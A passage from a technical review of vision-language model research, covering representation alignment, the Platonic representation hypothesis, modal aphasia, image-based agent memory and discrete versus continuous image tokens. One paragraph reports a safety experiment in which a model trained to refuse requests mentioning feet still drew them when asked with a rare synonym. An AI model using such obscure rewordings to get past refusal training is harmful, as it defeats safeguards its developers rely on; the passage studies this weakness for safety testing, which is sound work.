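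The link between poor alignment and known VLM failures is weaker. One study trained 37 LLaVA models with different vision encoders of the same architecture. Models whose encoders agreed more with the language model did better on four benchmarks of typical VLM mistakes, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. There was almost no correlation on two reasoning benchmarks, so the better-aligned encoders weren't simply better at everything. But the encoders had different training objectives, which could have affected both alignment and accuracy. Nobody improved a model's alignment and checked whether it made fewer mistakes.

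### Recalling facts from a picture

A model can also recognise an object but fail to use what it knows about that object. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (August 2025) compared questions that named an entity, such as Stonehenge, with questions that only showed it. They kept a question only if the model could identify the entity in the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could answer from an uninformative image without the name.

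Across seven models, including GPT-4V, accuracy was 84.7% when the question named the entity and 42.1% when only the picture identified it. The test kept only questions that the model had answered with the name present, which favours the named version. This filter can hardly explain the result for handwritten digits, where models solved sums such as "5 + 17" 98.7% of the time, but only 31.3% when a picture replaced the 5.

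No information was missing here, since the models could name what they saw. Ashok and colleagues asked for the answer directly, so the models had no chance to write "this is Stonehenge" first. Doing so would have given them both the picture and the name, which is the condition they had already passed. The result is therefore awkward for the view that converting perceptions into words only loses information. A word can also be the form in which the rest of the model can best use what it has recognised. (The reverse failure, in which a model can draw something from memory but not describe it, is known as modal aphasia.)

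Newer models still have this weakness, though apparently to a lesser degree. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces words in a question with matching images. Replacing one word lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing several lowered it by about 20. Models trained to reason lost less accuracy, which fits the idea that writing out the name of what an image shows helps, but changes to the prompt didn't reduce the loss.

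One proposed explanation is that VLMs use visual information too late. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in three small models, mainly the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B. When image vectors enter the language model, their nearest neighbours are already meaningful, so a patch showing a blueberry lies near visually related patches. The nearest neighbours of a word's embedding, however, are mostly variants of its spelling. They suggest that the model therefore processes the text in its early layers and does not use the image until late. They use "modality gap" for this delay and for the dominance of text, as well as for the distance between image and text representations.

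The main experiment copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the model's output changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Replacing the states at text positions gave a divergence of 34.23, compared with 0.20 at image positions. Much of this contrast comes from the design of the test, because the model produces its answer from the last text position and overwriting the late states there erases that answer. The late image states may also matter little because the text positions already contain the image information they need by then. Copying the early image states into the middle layers changed the output more, with a divergence of 0.89, which suggests that some of this information moves to the text positions in the middle layers.

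In a second experiment, they replaced some image vectors with the embeddings of similar words from the caption, and attention to those positions increased. This could be because words need more processing, as Shanbhag and colleagues argue, or because a word embedding stands out among image vectors. Other results are mixed. Disabling the 20 attention heads that focused most on the image lowered the share of accurate captions from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. In Qwen2-VL-2B, text positions paid more attention to the image than to other text, the opposite of the pattern in PaliGemma. The study used only 100 to 200 examples and no retraining, so its explanation of the imbalance is plausible but not established.

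### The Platonic representation hypothesis

All these measurements concern existing models, while the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about how models will develop. Huh and colleagues observed in 2024 that image and language models become more similar as they grow, and proposed that they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, as Balestriero and LeCun (2026) recount in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. The name refers to Plato's cave, where the shadows on the wall come from one set of objects.

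Researchers usually measure how many nearest neighbours the image and text representations share. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they use the image model to find the ten most similar images and the text model to find the ten most similar captions, then count the items that appear in both lists. This compares only the local structure of the two spaces and ignores any distance between them. Unrelated representations would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

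In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs under idealised conditions. They describe the world as a finite set of states $z$. Modality $m$ shows each state through a function $g_m$, which must produce different observations for different states. An encoder $f_m$ learns from positive pairs, meaning inputs that should get similar vectors, under a constraint that prevents it from giving every input the same vector. Suppose that all modalities pair up the same world states and that the training problem has only one solution, apart from rotated copies. Then

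$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h(z)$$

where $h$ is a single embedding of the world, common to all modalities, and $Q_m$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) specific to modality $m$. The proof is short. Since $g_m$ only relabels the states, every encoder is solving the same problem, and two encoders that never saw each other's data can differ by only one rotation.

Balestriero and LeCun call pairs that meet this condition "good views". Two captions of one scene, written by different people, are good views because they share the scene but not the wording. Two fragments of one caption are bad views because they also share wording, so the encoder uses some of its dimensions for wording, which has no counterpart in an image. Next-token prediction resembles training on bad views, since it pairs the start of a document with its continuation. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that this comparison is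 heuristic, but their measurements support it. The scene explained 80% of the embedding with good views, 66% with bad views and 61% with next-token prediction.

They then trained text encoders with 109 million parameters on descriptions of web images, without showing them any images, and compared them with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text.

| Text model | Training samples | Neighbours shared with DINOv2 |
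|---|---|---|
| Good-view JEPA | 21.6 million | 10.9% |
| Next-token prediction, same encoder | 900 million | 11.1% |
| Bad-view JEPA, same encoder | 900 million | 8.8% |
| Good-view JEPA | 900 million | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model | trillions of tokens | 15.4% |

The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples comes from the first two rows. The factor is uncertain because Balestriero and LeCun scored the next-token model only at the end of its training, and it may have reached 11% much earlier. Each good-view sample also contained three texts, so good views used 14 times less text, not 42. The comparison is cleaner for a smaller encoder, which reached 10.8% with good views and 7.1% with next-token prediction after 21.6 million samples each.

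Images also helped the text encoder indirectly, because two of the three texts for each image were written by a captioning model whose vision encoder came from CLIP. In a smaller run, the overlap fell from 10.7% to 6.0% when a text-only paraphrase replaced those captions. This indirect help weakens the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B, but not the comparison between training methods, which all used the same texts.

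Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, raises a more basic objection to the theorem. If both members of every positive pair show exactly the same world state, which is the most natural reading of "two observations of one scene", an encoder can give each state any fixed vector and make no prediction error. The image encoder could place mugs near kettles while the text encoder placed them near elephants, and both would be perfect solutions. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, the solutions form a 436-dimensional family, while the rotations of any one solution form only a 28-dimensional family. The theorem needs pairs that also link different but related states, so that the training problem determines which scenes belong close together.

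Li's objection shows that good views alone don't guarantee a unique solution, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes one. The experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions either. Captions omit much of a scene, and DINOv2 was trained on crops of single photographs, which are bad views. Li sets aside the 42-fold figure because it rests on single checkpoints, but accepts the ranking of the training methods as evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment. That ranking also counts against Gideoni and colleagues' view that misalignment comes from the data rather than from how models are trained, because changing the training pairs changed the alignment considerably even with the same texts and encoder.

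### One space or two that translate easily

Even under the theorem, a component trained on text might not be able to use a photograph's vector unchanged, because each pair of separately trained encoders needs its own rotation, which must first be found and applied. This is still translation between two spaces, though an unusually simple one. A map fitted on 30,000 captioned photographs matched DINOv2's vectors to the right caption out of 1,000 for 48% of test images, almost the same rate as with CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

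A rotation also transferred to new data better than more flexible maps. Balestriero and LeCun built a captioning system whose text decoder had not been trained on images, and fitted the map between the image and text spaces on one dataset. On a second dataset, a rotation scored 0.80 on a standard measure of caption quality, an unrestricted linear map 0.64 and a small neural network 0.59. This is good evidence that the two spaces share structure, since a map that merely memorised pairs wouldn't transfer so well.

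The common part is limited, however. Even the best text encoder shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours with DINOv2. In the captioning experiments, an image and its caption had an average cosine of only about 0.3 after rotation. The evidence therefore favours separate spaces that are easy to translate between for the content captions usually mention, and gives little support to a single space for everything. Nobody has yet tested the theorem on actions, and it doesn't cover the action-conditioned predictors that JEPAs use for planning.

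Better alignment could be harmful for some purposes. A camera's viewpoint counts as noise when the goal is to match photographs with captions, because captions rarely mention it. But Balestriero and LeCun point out that a robot acting on camera images has to keep track of the viewpoint. A space containing only what images and text agree on would leave out information the robot needs to move its arm.

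## Tests of what is lost when images and memories are put into words

A model can reproduce an image accurately from memory and still describe it wrongly. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) named this effect after aphasia, an inability to produce or understand language. They asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in writing. Apart from the actors' faces, the pictures nearly matched the originals, but the descriptions were full of mistakes. For the second Harry Potter film, the description put a lit wand in Harry's hand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear on the poster or in ChatGPT-5's picture.

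### A failure of access

Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared the pictures and descriptions with the real posters, drew up a checklist of requirements for each poster and marked both versions against it. Aerni and colleagues repeated this three times and corrected the results by hand. The descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements, and the pictures failed about 6%.

The 45% is somewhat inflated because the checklists included entries, such as "Snape is not present", that were based on inventions already found in the answers. Only the descriptions had invented people or objects, so they were bound to fail nearly all of these entries. In the one marking run that Aerni and colleagues list poster by poster, leaving those entries out reduces the failures to 43 of 122 requirements (35%) for the descriptions, which is still about seven times the 6 failures (5%) for the pictures.

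About three quarters of ChatGPT-5's mistakes in describing the poster were false statements, whereas ordinary captions are usually poor because they omit something. The model made these false statements even though the prompt asked for accuracy and told it not to mention anything absent from the poster. It had no picture in its context and had to recall the poster from its training. Its drawing showed that the system had stored the details. The information was lost when the stored memory was turned into text, so a longer description would not have helped.

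This argument depends on one model both drawing and describing the posters. If ChatGPT-5 passes the film's title to a separate image generator, the details may be stored only in that generator. Aerni and colleagues think this is unlikely, because ChatGPT-5 can edit images accurately over several messages, but OpenAI has not published the design. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 was also the only commercial system they could test, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok 3 and 4 couldn't reproduce the posters.

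### Training models to draw what they can't describe

Aerni and colleagues therefore trained two open models whose design they knew. Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, generates images as discrete tokens, while Harmon, with 1.5 billion, generates them as continuous embeddings. In both, they trained only the language model and froze the parts that encode and decode images, so anything the models learned about a picture had to be in the same weights that produce their text.

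One dataset contained 600 portraits of invented people, each with a name and a unique combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. After training, the models could draw a person accurately from the name alone. On multiple-choice questions about the same features, their accuracy was about a third as high and barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

The other dataset had an invented word for each of several shapes, colours, patterns and positions. Models trained on 80% of the possible combinations could also draw the rest, so they had learned what each word meant rather than just memorising whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but when asked in text which position a word stood for, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

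Both experiments trained the models to produce a picture from a name, but never a description from a name. The results show that knowledge learned through images doesn't spread to text by itself, but they don't show that a model couldn't learn to describe what it draws. Aerni and colleagues compare this to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't infer that B is A. They suggest a similar cause for the poster results, since web pages are more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a description of the poster. They also call modal aphasia a fundamental property of current models, but experiments that train in only one direction can't establish that.

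Modal aphasia is evidence against the claim about one shared space. Even with all the new knowledge in a single language model, what the model could use for drawing was mostly unavailable for answering questions. It is poor evidence that vectors are a better medium than tokens, because it occurred in both Janus-Pro, which uses discrete image tokens, and Harmon, which uses continuous embeddings. Harmon's result is less reliable because the model also struggled with simple text questions.

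An obvious remedy is to let a model draw the poster, look at the result and then describe it. Aerni and colleagues suggest something like this, but they only tried telling ChatGPT-5 to "first visualize" the poster, and its descriptions were still much worse than its pictures. ChatGPT-5 couldn't generate images while reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about whether the remedy works.

Their safety example used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten results on Google, and then trained it with text alone to refuse requests that mention feet. Averaged over three training runs, it refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase. In two of the runs, it never refused the rare phrase. A list of banned words would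 have the same weakness, but this model could draw feet in response to either wording, and its training to refuse one still mostly didn't carry over to the other. If a company tests such a model only with the wordings the company knows, it could easily miss what the model can draw.

### Searching images through text alone

Words do much better when a model has access to the image while it writes. In *Vision-Free Retrieval*, Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025) built LexiCLIP, an image search system that stores no image vectors. A VLM with 8 billion parameters first writes a detailed description of each image and a structured list of its objects and their attributes. A small text encoder then turns the descriptions and the user's query into vectors, and the search returns the image whose description is closest to the query. The matching still uses vectors, but all the image information in them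 comes from the VLM's text.

The table shows the percentage of searches in which the correct image ranked first. Flickr30K and COCO queries are single sentences, while Urban1k queries are long captions.

| System | Flickr30K | COCO | Urban1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large version) | 67.3 | 37.0 | 51.4 |
| OpenCLIP (2.5 billion parameters) | 79.5 | 51.3 | 81.9 |
| LexiCLIP, no extra training | 69.5 | 41.7 | 86.9 |
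| LexiCLIP, fine-tuned | 79.2 | 52.7 | 97.1 |

LexiCLIP's text encoder has only 0.3 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on descriptions of 1.5 million images, while OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-text pairs. That comparison leaves out the VLM that writes the descriptions, which was also trained on images. But a 1-billion-parameter version of that VLM worked almost as well, so the result doesn't depend on a very large one. Encoding descriptions instead of images also reduced the modality gap, from about 1.0 in SigLIP to 0.26.

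These benchmarks suit a text-based system because their queries are captions. LexiCLIP's lead over OpenCLIP was larger on shorter queries such as "a person with a white shirt". On a benchmark of such queries that Ntinou and colleagues made from Flickr30K, LexiCLIP had a mean average precision of 55.1, compared with 36.5 for OpenCLIP. The benchmark may have favoured LexiCLIP, because one of the two models that confirmed its right answers was closely related to the model that wrote LexiCLIP's descriptions.

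Ntinou and colleagues estimated what the descriptions leave out by comparing them with the labels in COCO, which cover 80 classes of object. The descriptions contained 69% of the labelled objects by exact name. The true share is probably higher, because "sofa" didn't count as a match for "couch". But the test only checks whether a description mentions an object, not whether it records the object's shape or position. Ntinou and colleagues expect the greatest losses in crowded scenes and scenes with many small objects.

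Retrieval therefore shows that text can hold enough detail to pick one photograph out of thousands, if the query is about things people normally mention. An agent's memory is a harder test, because the agent often has to store an observation before it's clear what it will need later.

### Keeping the original images

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, avoid this problem by storing the images themselves. VISTA is a harness, meaning the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. They tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games that come without instructions, so that a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score for each level depends on the number of actions the model takes, $a$, and the number a typical first-time human player takes, $h$:

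$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and the score for each game is capped at 100.

Claude Opus 5.0 scored 40.68 on the 25 public games with the benchmark organisers' harness and 100.00 with another harness, VISTA. With VISTA it took 7,302 actions, compared with a human reference of 17,135. The organisers' harness presents each frame as a text grid of numbers and discards the oldest turns when the context fills up. VISTA presents frames as images and saves every frame outside the context. The model can retrieve any earlier frame, enlarge any part of it, or read the exact colour values of chosen pixels. It also keeps two text files, one for the rules it has inferred and one for its current plans.

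The Opus comparison changes all of this and the reasoning effort at once. Han and colleagues added the parts one at a time with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Organisers' version, with text grids | 13.33 |
| Pictures in place of text grids | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, compressed when full | 65.82 |
| Two text files for notes | 70.05 |
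| Stored frames that the model can reopen | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 |

The rise from 13.33 to 47.32 does not show that pictures work better than text, because the 13.33 comes from the organisers' own run, which reached the model through a different interface. When Han and colleagues put text grids back into the complete VISTA harness, the score stayed about the same. The main difference was in token use. A 64 by 64 grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as a picture, and each game used 71.9 million tokens with grids and 30.7 million with pictures.

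Adding stored frames, which produced a 24-point gain, is the most informative step for memory. The model already had its own notes and a compressed history, but it did much better once it could go back to the original frames. In one game, the board reset and the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map. This step also stopped the harness from sending up to seven frames after every action, so part of the gain could come from a less crowded context.

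VISTA's memory consists of pixels, so its success is not evidence for latent memory. It may even be evidence against one common form, which saves only the vectors from the first viewing of a frame. When VISTA's model reopens a frame and enlarges a corner, the vision encoder computes new vectors for that corner at a higher resolution, which saved vectors alone would not allow. Han and colleagues did not test a version that stored vectors, so VISTA doesn't show how large this disadvantage would be.

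The rest of the system relies heavily on words. The model reasons in text, writes a prediction before each action and keeps its own description of the rules in a text file. The last five points came from reading colours as numbers. This turns part of the image into text, and it helped because the model did not see the image exactly enough.

ARC-AGI-3 is also unusually easy to put into words, because its frames are small grids that text can record without loss. A system called Tycho reached 100.00 with both models by turning the games into computer programs. When Han and colleagues rendered the games in 3D, GPT-5.6 Sol's score with VISTA fell to 84.12 and the model needed more than twice as many actions. They add that the public games may have been in the models' training data. The gain also appeared on 39 mazes and line-tracing puzzles from another benchmark, BabyVision, where accuracy rose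 from 41.0% to 63.2%. Each puzzle has a single image and nothing to remember, so looking again at part of an image evidently helps even without a history.

### Memories stored as vectors

Yu and colleagues propose memory as one use of latent space. The best-known examples of latent memory improve on their baselines, but few of the comparisons isolate the effect of storing vectors.

*VisMem* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets a VLM use special tokens to call up a memory while it writes. A small network forms a query from the model's current hidden states and the image vectors, and one of two trained add-ons uses the query to produce latent tokens. The short-term add-on produces 8 tokens that carry detail from the current image, and the long-term one produces 16 that carry general knowledge. Across 12 benchmarks, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 54.5 to 65.5. Ordinary fine-tuning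 reached 56.5, and Vision-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to improve written reasoning, reached 62.5, three points below VisMem.

None of the 15 methods in that comparison was a text memory, and VisMem doesn't store past observations. Its short-term memory goes back to an image that is still available, and its long-term memory is knowledge held in trained weights. On a test with several images per question, the score rose from 57.4 without memory to 65.6 with short-term memory alone and 69.8 with both. The gain depended on when the system called up memory. When it did so at every opportunity, the score was 56.0, slightly worse than with no memory.

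CoMEM is closer to a store of records. *Towards General Continuous Memory for Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses it to give a VLM Wikipedia images and text relevant to a question. CoMEM compresses each item, which averages 644 tokens, into 8 vectors. That is about 80 tokens per vector, well above the ten or so that Kuratov and colleagues found such systems can store without loss, so CoMEM must be keeping the gist of each item and dropping the wording. Wu and colleagues report average gains of 8.0% for Qwen2-VL and 7.7% for Qwen2.5-VL on six English benchmarks.

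Before training CoMEM, Wu and colleagues ran a simpler test. They gave the VLM the same items either as ordinary input or as hidden states it had computed from them earlier. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Model and memory | InfoSeek | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no memory | 22.5 | 35.0 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary input | 18.2 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hidden states | 28.6 | 37.3 | 44.4 |
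| Qwen2-VL, no memory | 17.9 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, ordinary input | 20.5 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, hidden states | 29.3 | 37.7 | 38.9 |

Hidden states outperformed ordinary input on all three benchmarks with the newer model, but on only one with the older model. For Qwen2-VL on A-OKVQA, they did worse than using no memory. The comparison also does not test words against vectors, because the ordinary input included the pictures, which enter a VLM as patch vectors. A more likely reason for the newer model's poor results with ordinary input is that ten long items crowded the context. Consistent with this, deleting some of the image vectors from the context raised the InfoSeek score from 18.2 to 24.2.

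*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) compares a latent memory with text memories, though for agents that work in text. MemGen monitors a frozen language model as it generates text and can insert latent tokens, produced by a trained add-on, at the end of a clause or sentence. It beat ExpeL and AWM, which retrieve stored experience and put it into the context, by up to 38.22%. But MemGen trains its add-on on past attempts, while the text systems store what they learn externally. Its largest lead over GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also trains on past attempts, was 13.44%. Much of the advantage over text memories could therefore come from training rather than from the latent format.

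### What is hardest to put into words

*Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closest to comparing words and vectors on the same content. Li and Shi gave a system one sample each of 20 people, sounds or paintings and later asked it to recognise them from a different recording or photograph. One version stored a description that a capable multimodal model wrote to help with recognition. The other stored a vector from an encoder specialised for that kind of content.

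The descriptions achieved 93% of the specialised encoder's recall for everyday sounds, such as someone typing on a keyboard, but only 11% for recognising a speaker's voice. Many people have a high-pitched voice with an accent, and English has few words for the differences between their voices. The descriptions also did poorly on faces and tone of voice.

However, the advantage depended on having the right vector. In another test, each photograph contained two people or two paintings, and the system had to remember a particular one. The figures are the share of these people or paintings that it later recognised.

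| What the memory stored | Faces | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Text description of the one to remember | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| One vector for the whole scene | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| One vector for the right region | 0.96 | 0.36 |

A vector for the whole scene did worse than words because it mixed the person to remember with everything else in the picture. On photographs of people at different ages, the share of faces recognised was 0.54 with a VLM's own general-purpose image vectors and 0.81 with a specialised face encoder. So a latent memory built from a VLM's ordinary vectors would also lose some of what distinguishes one face from another, though much less than a caption would.

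Li and Shi recommend vectors for identity and text for facts. Their system recognises a face by its vector, converts the result into a name, and uses the name to look up facts stored as text, such as the person's job. A simpler system, which finds the nearest face in an external index and gives the model the name as text, was equally accurate, at 81%. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, also concludes that text alone is insufficient for agents that work with several modalities.

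Words are worst at conveying what distinguishes one individual from others of the same kind, such as a voice or a face. They are next worst at conveying exact positions and small objects in crowded scenes. Text can record these details, but VISTA suggests that keeping the image is simpler than keeping either words or vectors. Names, categories, facts and rules lose little when put into words, and a model can often use them more easily in that form.

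## Large-scale training with discrete tokens and with continuous outputs

The VLMs described so far take in images as vectors but usually produce only text. A model that also generates images or speech can output them as discrete tokens or continuous vectors. Laboratories have trained both kinds of model at large scale, which allows better comparisons than the small experiments with Coconut.

### Images and sound as codes

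The discrete approach relies on a codebook, a numbered list of vectors learned from data. An encoder computes a vector for each part of an image, and the tokeniser replaces that vector with the nearest codebook entry, whose number becomes the token. A language model can then predict image tokens as it predicts words, and a separate decoder turns the predicted tokens back into pixels. *Emu3* (2024) describes a single transformer trained from scratch in this way on text, images and video. Its successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

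Rounding a vector to the nearest codebook entry loses detail. LongCat-Next, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, reduces the loss by rounding several times. If $r_0$ is the encoder's vector, each level $l$ picks the codebook entry $q_l$ nearest to what the earlier levels left over:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} - q_l \qquad\qquad \hat z = q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_L$$

For example, a first codebook with the values 0, 0.5 and 1 would round 0.73 to 0.5 and leave a remainder of 0.23. A second codebook with the values −0.2, 0 and 0.2 would round that remainder to 0.2, so the two codes together give 0.7.

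*LongCat-Next* (2026) uses eight levels with 16,384 entries each. A code from one level conveys up to 14 bits, so eight codes convey up to 112 bits, compared with about 17 for a word piece. The model adds the embeddings of the eight codes to make one input vector, and a small extra network produces all eight codes for each new position. A discrete model can therefore raise its bandwidth by emitting several tokens per step, which the capacity argument for vectors does not account for.

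What the codes describe also matters. Many earlier tokenisers learned to reproduce pixels, whereas Meituan's rounds the features of an encoder that had already learned to answer questions about images. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that a model may not learn to predict codes well even if they reconstruct an image faithfully.

Meituan's team tested how much rounding hurts by training a 7-billion-parameter language model with either continuous image vectors or the discrete codes they are rounded to. The first column gives the training tokens, in billions, for the initial stage and the later stages.

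| Training tokens | Image input | OCRBench | DocVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 4 | Vectors | 779 | 88.2 | 49.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.1 + 4 | Codes | 598 | 78.0 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| 5 + 4 | Vectors | 776 | 88.9 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| 5 + 4 | Codes | 720 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| 5 + 300 | Vectors | 858 | 96.0 | 58.0 | 75.0 |
| 5 + 300 | Codes | 844 | 96.0 | 60.0 | 74.0 |

With little training data, the discrete codes did much worse than continuous features, especially at reading text in images (OCRBench and DocVQA). With 300 billion tokens, the difference almost disappeared. The codes probably need more data because the model has to learn the meaning of each one from scratch, while continuous features are easier to align with language.

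The finished LongCat-Next has 68.5 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. It also performed about as well as Qwen3-VL-A3B, a model of similar active size that takes continuous image vectors, scoring better on 11 of 21 benchmarks. Its largest deficit was in counting objects, where it scored 82.1 against 90.6, but the two models were trained on different data, so the discrete codes may not be the cause. Kuaishou, another Chinese company, reports in its *Kelix Technical Report* (2026) that a fully discrete model matched VLMs with continuous image features on understanding.

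These results suggest that a model can understand images well without receiving them as continuous vectors. They provide little evidence about reasoning, because both versions in Meituan's test answered in text. The codes also depend on a continuous encoder, and the model immediately converts them back into embeddings.

### Generating vectors one at a time

A model can also generate the vectors directly. *Multimodal Latent Language Modeling with Next-Token Diffusion* (Sun, Bao and colleagues, 2024) introduces LatentLM, which predicts words with an ordinary softmax layer but uses a different output layer for images and sound. That layer can't simply predict the vector with the smallest average error, because if the next patch could show a white mug or a black one, that vector would show a grey one.

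LatentLM uses diffusion, a method that turns random noise into one plausible result. During training, it mixes the correct vector $x_i$ with noise $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen level $s$, where $a_s$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. A small network, the diffusion head, then learns to estimate the noise from the mixture and the transformer's hidden state $h_i$:

$$x_i^{(s)} = \sqrt{a_s}\,x_i + \sqrt{1-a_s}\,\epsilon \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_i^{(s)}, s, h_i)\big\|^2$$

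The head generates a vector by starting from pure noise and removing its estimate of the noise over several rounds, while the large transformer runs only once per vector. Outputs vary because the starting noise is random. The finished vector becomes the next input, much as in Coconut, except that training supplies a correct target for it.

Errors can still build up from one vector to the next, which is where the variance problem arises. LatentLM's vectors come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that reconstructs it. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the vector, and the decoder receives a random value from that range. In practice, the encoder learns to shrink the spread of some numbers almost to zero, because exact values are easier to decode.

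Suppose the spread of one number has shrunk to 0.01 and its correct value is 0.5. If the diffusion head produces 0.6, the error is ten times the spread, so the transformer gets an input unlike anything in its training. Its predictions are then likely to keep getting worse as the sequence continues.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, the σ-VAE, takes the choice of spread away from the encoder. The encoder outputs only the mean $\mu$, and training adds noise of the same size $\sigma$ to every number:

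$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{minimise}\;\; \|\hat x - x\|^2 + \beta\|\mu\|^2$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of the input $x$. The method draws a new $\sigma$ for each example from a distribution whose width the designer sets. The second term discourages the encoder from making $\mu$ so large that the noise no longer matters. With a spread of 0.5, the error of 0.1 in the example is a fifth of the spread, well within the variation in the transformer's training inputs.

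More noise makes the model more tolerant of errors but reduces how much information each number can carry. If the means have a variance of 1 and the noise has a spread of 0.5, each number can carry at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1/0.25)$, or about 1.2 bits. In LatentLM's basic setting, image quality still improved steadily as the spread increased. The spread made little difference to a diffusion model that generates the whole image at once, because errors cannot build up from one part of the image to the next.

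*Hyperspherical Latents Improve Continuous-Token Autoregressive Generation* (2025) attributes a related instability to drift in vector length and proposes keeping that length fixed. It reports that generating images piece by piece works better than filling in masked parts when the pieces are discrete tokens, but worse when they are continuous. This fits the argument that rounding to a token corrects small errors.

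### Quality and cost compared

Sun and colleagues compared LatentLM with a model that used image codes and with Transfusion, which applies diffusion to whole images inside a language model. All three had about 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. Image error (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real images.

| Model | Image error (lower is better) | Match to prompt | Captioning | Question answering |
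|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image codes | 16.92 | 29.33 | 37.4 | 30.2 |
| Transfusion | 16.10 | 28.66 | 43.4 | 35.4 |
| LatentLM | 14.54 | 28.75 | 54.5 | 38.7 |

LatentLM did better than the code-based model on every measure except how well the image matched the prompt, and the quality of the code-based model's images seemed to level off during training. But the code-based model took its codes from the tokeniser of LlamaGen, an image generator, and had no equivalent of Meituan's question-answering encoder. Meituan's later result suggests that better codes and more data would have removed most of the gap in understanding. Whether they would also have closed the gap in image quality is unknown, because Meituan's matched test didn't cover generation.

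Continuous vectors helped most clearly in speech. VALL-E 2, which generates speech as codes, needs 75 steps for each second of sound. LatentLM needed 7.5 and still made fewer word errors (1.2% against 1.5%) and matched the speaker's voice slightly more closely. At 3.75 steps per second, it did worse than VALL-E 2 on both measures. The higher capacity of a vector does save steps here, although each vector also takes several rounds of denoising in the small head.

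Discrete tokens can be more efficient in other ways. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) reports about 30% higher training throughput with discrete tokens than with continuous vectors, because a laboratory can convert its images to tokens once and store them compactly. *Emu3.5* describes a way to predict many image tokens in parallel, which makes generation up to 20 times faster. So neither format is more efficient in general.

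Continuous outputs may generalise better to new combinations of attributes. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compared two models that generate simple coloured shapes in sequence, one using discrete codes and the other continuous vectors. On combinations from their training data, the code-based model scored 86.7% and the continuous model 90.2%. On two sets of unseen combinations, the code-based model scored 38.5% and 6.2%, and the continuous model 64.1% and 46.9%. But the images were synthetic, and nobody has shown the same effect in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

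### Predicting the meaning of an answer

LatentLM still has to generate every piece of its output. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts one embedding for a whole answer and generates no words during its main training. A vision encoder processes the image or video, a text encoder turns the correct answer into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and a predictor is trained to produce that vector from the visual features and the question. The loss is contrastive, like CLIP's. A separate decoder can turn the predicted vector into words when text is needed.

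The motive is that the same question can have many correct answers with different wording. For example, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" both correctly describe what will happen if someone flips a light switch, though they share no words. A VLM has to learn to predict either wording token by token, while the text encoder can place both near the same point in embedding space.

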